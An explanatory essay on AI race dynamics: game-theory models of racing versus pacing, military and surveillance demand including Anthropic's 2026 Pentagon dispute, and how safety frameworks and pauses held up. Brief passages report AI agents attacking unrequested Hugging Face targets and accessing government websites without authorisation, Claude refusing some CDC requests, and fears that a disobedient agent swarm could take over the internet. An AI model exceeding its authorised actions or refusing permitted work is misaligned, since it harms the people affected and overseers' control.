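| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, risk rises as teams know more. Teams that know nothing all take the same moderate precautions. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer, because that gives it the best chance of winning. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. It can take every precaution when its lead is large, but it drops nearly all of them when a rival is close.

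More information can sometimes reduce the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of only 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows the capabilities of both. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

AI companies are probably closest to the right-hand column, since anyone can test a rival's model on the day it goes on sale. Letting outsiders inspect AI companies could still help, because the information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is about capability, and the teams in it cannot make agreements. Companies that did agree to slow down would need to know whether the others were complying, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

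The model has other limits. It describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and share the market. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, though in practice a business may pay more for an AI system that reliably follows instructions. It also assumes that the teams agree on how dangerous a given level of safety is and how bad a disaster would be, but real companies disagree about both.

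A company can feel enmity towards its rivals without spite. If it believes they would misuse powerful AI, it will think it very important to win, and in the model this makes it less careful. Many people at AI companies believe some version of this about a competitor or about China, so sincere moral concern can make the race more dangerous.

### Two companies, three games

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how much a company's choice depends on the harm it expects. Two equal companies each decide whether to pace or race. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and each company loses *D* if there is a disaster. The chance of disaster is 5% if both pace, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. If there is no disaster, a company that races alone wins 90% of the time, and companies that make the same choice each win half the time.

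A company that races alone can therefore expect 80% × 90% × 100 = 72 from the prize, minus 20% of *D*. The table shows what one company can expect in each case.

| Case | Expected result | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 | *D* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 47.5 − 0.05*D* | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| It races, its rival paces | 72 − 0.2*D* | 52 | 32 | 12 |
| It paces, its rival races | 8 − 0.2*D* | −12 | −32 | −52 |
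| Both race | 35 − 0.3*D* | 5 | −25 | −55 |

When *D* is 100, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 52 instead of 42.5 if the rival paces, and 5 instead of −12 if the rival races. So both companies race and get 5 each, though they would get 42.5 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition in 2026 saying that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

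Racing stays the better choice for every *D* below about 163. Between 163 and 270, each company does best by copying the other. At 200, for example, a company should pace if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls as *D* rises, from 91% at 170 to 13% at 250. Above 270, a company should pace even if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than the better chance at the prize is worth.

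In Grace's game, any building brought the full risk of disaster, but here each company that races adds to the risk, so a company can do some good by pacing alone. How much good depends on the number of competitors. Suppose several others would race anyway, and one company's restraint lowered the chance of disaster only from 30% to 28%. The point above which it should pace alone would rise from 270 to 1,390. I find this the most convincing explanation of why people who are sincerely worried about AI keep building it, though it is also a convenient excuse.

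*D* also depends on whose losses the company counts. A company that counts only its own money cannot lose much more than everything it has, so its *D* may be close to the value of the prize, and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it also counts harm to the public, *D* could be far higher. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In this example, ethical restraint changes which game the company is in by making it count that harm.

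A company that slows down alone may not get its rival to slow down too. If one company estimates *D* at 300 and the other at 100, the first paces and the second races. The chance of disaster is then 20%, lower than if both had raced, but the less worried company will almost certainly lead.

In the middle range, a company's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its beliefs about harm. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Such statements can make each company more confident that the others will slow down, but they are easy to make. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that companies would not have to sacrifice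 "commercial advantage" if they slowed down together. But competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so among themselves.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this is supposed to work. When a company adopts a responsible practice, people who care about that practice choose to work there. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure, and competitors can copy any safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

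This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Anthropic's prospectus warns that employees may leave if they feel the company is not living up to its values, according to Nolan. But the evidence that other companies respond is mostly Amodei's account. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much recruits care.

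The practices that spread this way are also probably fairly cheap. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Turning such customers away costs money, but a competitor can do the same without falling behind on capabilities. A company that releases a weaker model than its rival's could put much more of its revenue at risk, and might lose recruits who want to work on the most capable systems.

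Amodei acknowledges that although the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Even a careful leader gives its rivals a better model to beat and shows investors that the next one may be profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is trying to build. Amodei thinks that careful work can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

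The two-company example suggests another way better practice could backfire. If it halved every chance of disaster, racing would be the better choice for any *D* up to 430, instead of 163. Two companies with a *D* of 200 would then both race, with a 15% chance of disaster. That is half the 30% risk they would have faced if they had raced without better practice, but triple the 5% risk if they would otherwise have trusted each other enough to pace.

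A careful company might avoid some of this by following close behind the leader. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works from that position, but less powerfully. Nobody has measured the difference. If it is small, Anthropic could give up a few months of its lead and keep most of its influence over how other companies behave, and it would mainly lose revenue.

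## Can ethical limits hold against military and surveillance demand?

An ordinary customer who dislikes an AI company's rules can decline to buy. A government can also bar the company from public contracts, press its other customers to drop it, or use emergency powers to force it to supply what it refused to provide. The government can classify the work too, so that the company never learns how its product was used.

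Armies want AI largely because they fear what their rivals will do with it. In Ukraine, for example, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can recognise its target and finish the attack alone still works when the link fails, so an army that gives up this ability on principle will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

Police and intelligence agencies worry less about rivals than militaries do, but they want to buy what critics fear, which is the ability to watch huge numbers of people cheaply. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and more than 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Software that transcribes calls and recognises faces removes much of that labour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced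 later unrest. The suppliers also developed more software afterwards, including commercial products, so demand for surveillance can speed up a technology's development as well as steer it.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage, because its analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June the company announced it would not renew the contract. According to internal emails, the work might eventually have brought in $250 million a year, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of $137 billion.

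A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of things the company would not build, including weapons, and surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion because it wasn't sure the work would fit its principles and because it lacked some of the required security certificates.

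Project Maven continued with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. By February 2024 American officers were using it to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Losing Google may have delayed the project, but nobody has published an estimate of how long.

Google loosened its position well before it dropped the pledge. In 2021 it agreed to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2022 it took a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When employees occupied offices in 2024 to protest against the Israeli contract, Google fired about 50 people. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition in AI and wrote that democracies should lead in the field. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law,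 but they list no forbidden uses. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. The company made it because it was afraid of losing its engineers, and by 2024 it was evidently much less afraid of that.

### Police facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted police facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Some of the concern was about accuracy. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

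IBM withdrew all its general-purpose facial recognition products. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until a national law governed the technology, and five years later Congress still had not passed one. None of the three gave up much. Microsoft had not been selling facial recognition to American police, and a sheriff's office in Oregon had been paying Amazon about $7 a month for Rekognition.

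That office stopped using Rekognition, but police had many other suppliers. Clearview AI, a start-up that built its database by copying photographs from social media and other websites, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on it. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that immigration officers were identifying people with a phone app. IBM itself signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a British government biometrics system that included facial recognition. It said the system was not for mass surveillance.

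Legal limits have changed police practice more, although officers sometimes evade them. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match, and under a 2024 settlement they may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post found that officers there had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

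### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Government buyers let Google and the facial recognition companies stop supplying them, but when Anthropic refused a demand in 2026, the government tried to punish it.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted those terms when it gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

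That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, a problem a better model might fix. It objected to surveillance because AI allows monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For instance, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but a model that combined millions of them could build a profile of almost anyone, and every step might be lawful.

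On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

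Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access within hours. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, the under secretary who had written the case for it wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their unfinished contract.

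OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the deal had safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

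Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on 26 March, as Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) records. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

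The final rulings split the same way. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's case rested on a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation, but by the end of the proceedings nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the military has it. In September the Washington court upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had spoken of "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

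| Government measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by the San Francisco court |
| Hegseth's order of the same day | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Struck down in San Francisco |
| Designation under a military procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | Struck down in San Francisco |
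| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider boycott has no legal force. Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

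The majority's concern has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and a commander would not want to discover in battle that a model will refuse a request. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before they deploy it. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company without trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

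It is hard to know what Anthropic's limits achieved in practice. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. By keeping them, Anthropic withheld its consent and forced a public argument about uses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed in a procurement document, but the Pentagon could still turn to other models.

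Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because defence contractors would leave. The injunction prevented most of that loss, and the company went on to its record share sale. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, weeks after the ban, officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

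### Thirteen years of talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty covering arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before any army relied on them. Armies gave up little by accepting that ban because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy. They would lose more by giving up autonomy, which can keep a drone on target when jamming cuts it off from its operator, as happens in Ukraine.

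A conference to review the treaty opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the ambassador due to chair the relevant committee suggested taking until 2028, and that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

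But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. After an all-night session, the members settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. The Guardian's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), attributes this outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result more accurately than reports of a collapse, because governments have agreed for the first time to start writing a text, though they have not agreed to be bound by it.

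The experts have two years to produce the text. Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together.

The governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it changed what most other armies did for a quarter of a century. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

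### Arming within limits

Amodei does not oppose military AI. In his January 2026 essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, he compares future AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre and asks whether a dictator who controlled one could dominate the world. If so, a democracy with nothing comparable could not defend itself. But he also wants "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", in a passage that Judge Lin quotes.

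A coup needs soldiers who will obey, and a police state needs informers. Both have sometimes failed because people refused to cooperate. Fully autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would make a government less dependent on that cooperation. If a democracy adopted these technologies without limits, even to defend itself from dictators, it might lose one of its own protections against dictatorship.

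The Pentagon's supporters reply that elected governments should decide such things, within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful uses of what it has sold. This principle is hard to dispute, because nobody elected Amodei. But Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests it did not want a veto. It would come close to having one only if its model were so far ahead that the military could not do without it.

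The argument for arming within limits also does nothing to slow AI development. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, they have a reason to build it quickly, and Amodei's proposals for pacing are designed to preserve the American lead over China.

### Does military demand rule out a slowdown?

Some people conclude that no general slowdown is possible. They argue that governments unable to agree on how to use a weapon are unlikely to agree to limit how capable their AI becomes. An army cannot see inside its rivals' secret programmes, so it will assume the worst. If a developer at home slows down, the government can pay another to continue, or use a law like the Defense Production Act against the first.

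The argument is strong against a slowdown by one country acting alone, but it overstates how much of AI progress militaries pay for. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, at most $200 million over two years, was worth less than 1% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Commercial customers and investors are paying for frontier AI development, and the Pentagon would struggle to replace them if they stopped. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending this year equal to nearly three-quarters of the American defence budget of around a trillion dollars.

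Much of what armies want from AI doesn't depend on frontier models. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank has to run on a small chip inside the drone, so a limit on giant training runs would barely affect it. Cyber operations are the main exception, because the most capable general models are also the best at finding weaknesses in software. An agreement to slow frontier development would mean armies giving up future cyber weapons, and they would want to know that their rivals were doing the same.

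Armies also have reasons to want AI that people understand. The Pentagon's memo against Anthropic described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and objected to operating a "black box". Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded this was true of every AI model, including those it kept buying. An officer who took the memo seriously would want more time for testing and interpretability research, as long as the enemy was not using that time to get ahead.

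A slowdown is possible despite military demand, but governments would probably insist on exemptions for defence. A broad exemption would defeat the purpose, since a model built for the military could be as dangerous as one built for the public.

### Uses and capabilities

Limits on how a technology is used have lasted longer than limits on developing its capabilities. Google kept its pledge for more than six years. Microsoft's and Amazon's restrictions on police facial recognition have lasted almost as long, and Anthropic kept its two limits despite a direct threat from the government. But the voluntary moratorium on gene splicing lasted only about seven months, and AI companies ignored the request for a six-month pause in 2023. Developers have also promised in their safety frameworks to hold back dangerous models under certain conditions, but these promises are newer and harder to judge.

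The comparison is biased in favor of limits on uses, because companies lose much less money by keeping them. A company that refuses to sell facial recognition to the police can go on improving its other products and selling them to everyone else. Google gave up its pledge as military contracts grew more attractive and its employees lost influence.

There is no sign that any of these limits slowed AI development. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Project Maven, facial recognition became more accurate, and Anthropic released more capable models throughout its dispute with the Pentagon. The limits may even have encouraged development slightly. Anthropic could refuse the government and keep dealing with it partly because officials wanted Mythos. That gives a company that hopes to refuse the next demand another reason to build the most capable model it can.

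## Have AI developers held back when they said they would?

AI developers have held back several times, but usually for weeks rather than months. Over the same years, they weakened their written promises to hold back.

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, published policies where a developer states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, six months after the open letter asking for a pause. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would write such policies and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

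### A threshold and a brake

To write a framework, a developer first names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as guiding someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. It then decides what protection a model with that ability would need, which might include filters that block dangerous answers and security that can stop criminals from stealing the model. The developer tests each new model for the ability. If a model has it, the developer continues work only once the protection is ready.

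People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on such a rule, because those who think the danger is remote don't expect ever to reach the threshold. The developer also has a reason to finish its safeguards early, since late safeguards would delay its product.

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. It released the model that month with stricter safeguards, so it never had to halt. But about a week earlier it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing the model. A developer that sets its own requirements can meet a deadline either by doing the required work or by loosening the requirements.

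OpenAI did worse at keeping a promise about computing resources. In July 2023 it pledged to devote, over the next four years, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing this research ten months later, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received close to that amount.

### The exceptions widen

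Anthropic's 2023 policy already let the company loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later exceptions covered ordinary competition.

| Policy | When the developer would stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its safeguards are not ready for a more powerful model | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
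| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model still poses "critical" risk after safeguards | None for what rivals do |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | The delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead |

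OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk is less demanding than it looks. Once one company is selling a dangerous model, a second may add little to the total risk, so OpenAI could justify relaxing its safeguards a great deal. Other companies reasoned similarly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company makes its safeguards depend on the others, the least careful company has a great deal of influence over all of them.

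Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it replaced its commitment to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, describes the result as a policy without a brake, in which the company publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. That is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic still promised to delay development while it held a significant lead and could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk. But such a delay can't last long when rivals are only a few months behind.

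Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that stops alone may remove only a little of the danger. This was already true in 2023, when Anthropic hoped its promise would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. By 2026 other companies had written frameworks, but no government had made them all stop at the same thresholds.

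Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the change was understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that alarms people. A fixed threshold at least gives employees and outsiders a definite point at which to ask why the company hasn't stopped.

Some supporters of the frameworks never expected companies to keep every promise under pressure. They hoped that once several developers had tried a safeguard, legislators could require it of everyone. On that view, a broken promise does less harm, provided legislators act before companies abandon the safeguard.

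### Companies ask for a slower pace

Quartz reported in June that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The call came four months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Clark and Favaro wanted several well-funded developers to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. They wrote that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which company was in front (quoted in News Times, 2026).

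The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July. More than 1,200 employees signed it, including Amodei, Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research.

The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That probably helped them collect signatures, since someone could want a way to slow development without wanting to use it that summer. It also let their employers carry on as before. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

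Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but in August the two seemed to swap roles. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. By 9 September OpenAI was asking for someone to slow the whole race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

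Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, less than a month after Anthropic said it did not need to pause. He gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally disobedient swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

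The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The only step Anthropic committed to immediately was admitting evaluators.

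Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense". He compared studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to expect more from safety research now. But a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to train inspectors and develop ways to check rival companies, neither of which required a dangerous model.

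Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, gave their endorsements within hours. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would help maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). None of the endorsements committed a company to a particular delay.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Amodei says it calls for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. A company that signs a voluntary accord may find it embarrassing to back out, but it can do so without breaking the law.

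In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out what a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

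### What the companies actually stopped

Developers train a model in stages, and they can stop one stage while continuing another. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often by running code or using other software, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's main pause in August affected reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's delay in November affected pretraining.

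The table lists the main slowdowns that the two companies announced, with the models they released around the same time.

| Announced in 2026 | What the company held back | Length | Models released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, early September |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date | GPT-6 Astra, early September |
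| Late September, OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | GPT-6.2, by November |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | GPT-6.2, by November |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Claude Fable 5.2, earlier in November |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in capability research | 14 days after training | Claude Fable 5.2, earlier in November |

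OpenAI's August slowdown is the clearest case of a developer acting on its framework. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said on 7 August it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework committed it to pause development at that level while it worked out further protection. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development in response to safety concerns.

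*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these functions case by case. The company also required stronger barriers between experiments and the internet, and monitored more of its training and tests. On 18 August, many of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, but some of its training and testing continued. If OpenAI had promised to halt all development of a critical model, it kept that promise only in part.

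OpenAI then began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after its first warning. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The release may have complied with the framework, which allowed work to resume once there were adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was judging the safeguards under its own rules, which it was already planning to revise.

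Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

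OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 when the model was close to release and competitors were selling theirs, which is perhaps the best evidence that safety staff could affect a commercial decision. The company was not out of the market for long, since it had released GPT-6.2 by November.

Anthropic had less immediate pressure to stop. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the pause in pretraining and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was willing to postpone the run further if necessary. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of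 advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), though Claude Fable 5.2 had come out earlier that month.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But the model may arrive less than six weeks late. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay does not cover all of Anthropic's research and development. The company could use some of the time and compute to improve existing models with reinforcement learning, or to plan a better pretraining run.

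A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved to the next stage as planned. Another replied that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of capability researchers to safety work. If so, the delay is harder to dismiss as a scheduled gap between stages, though outsiders would need to know the original plan to measure it.

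The 14-day waiting period is a smaller step. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and will presumably decide for itself which models advance the frontier.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

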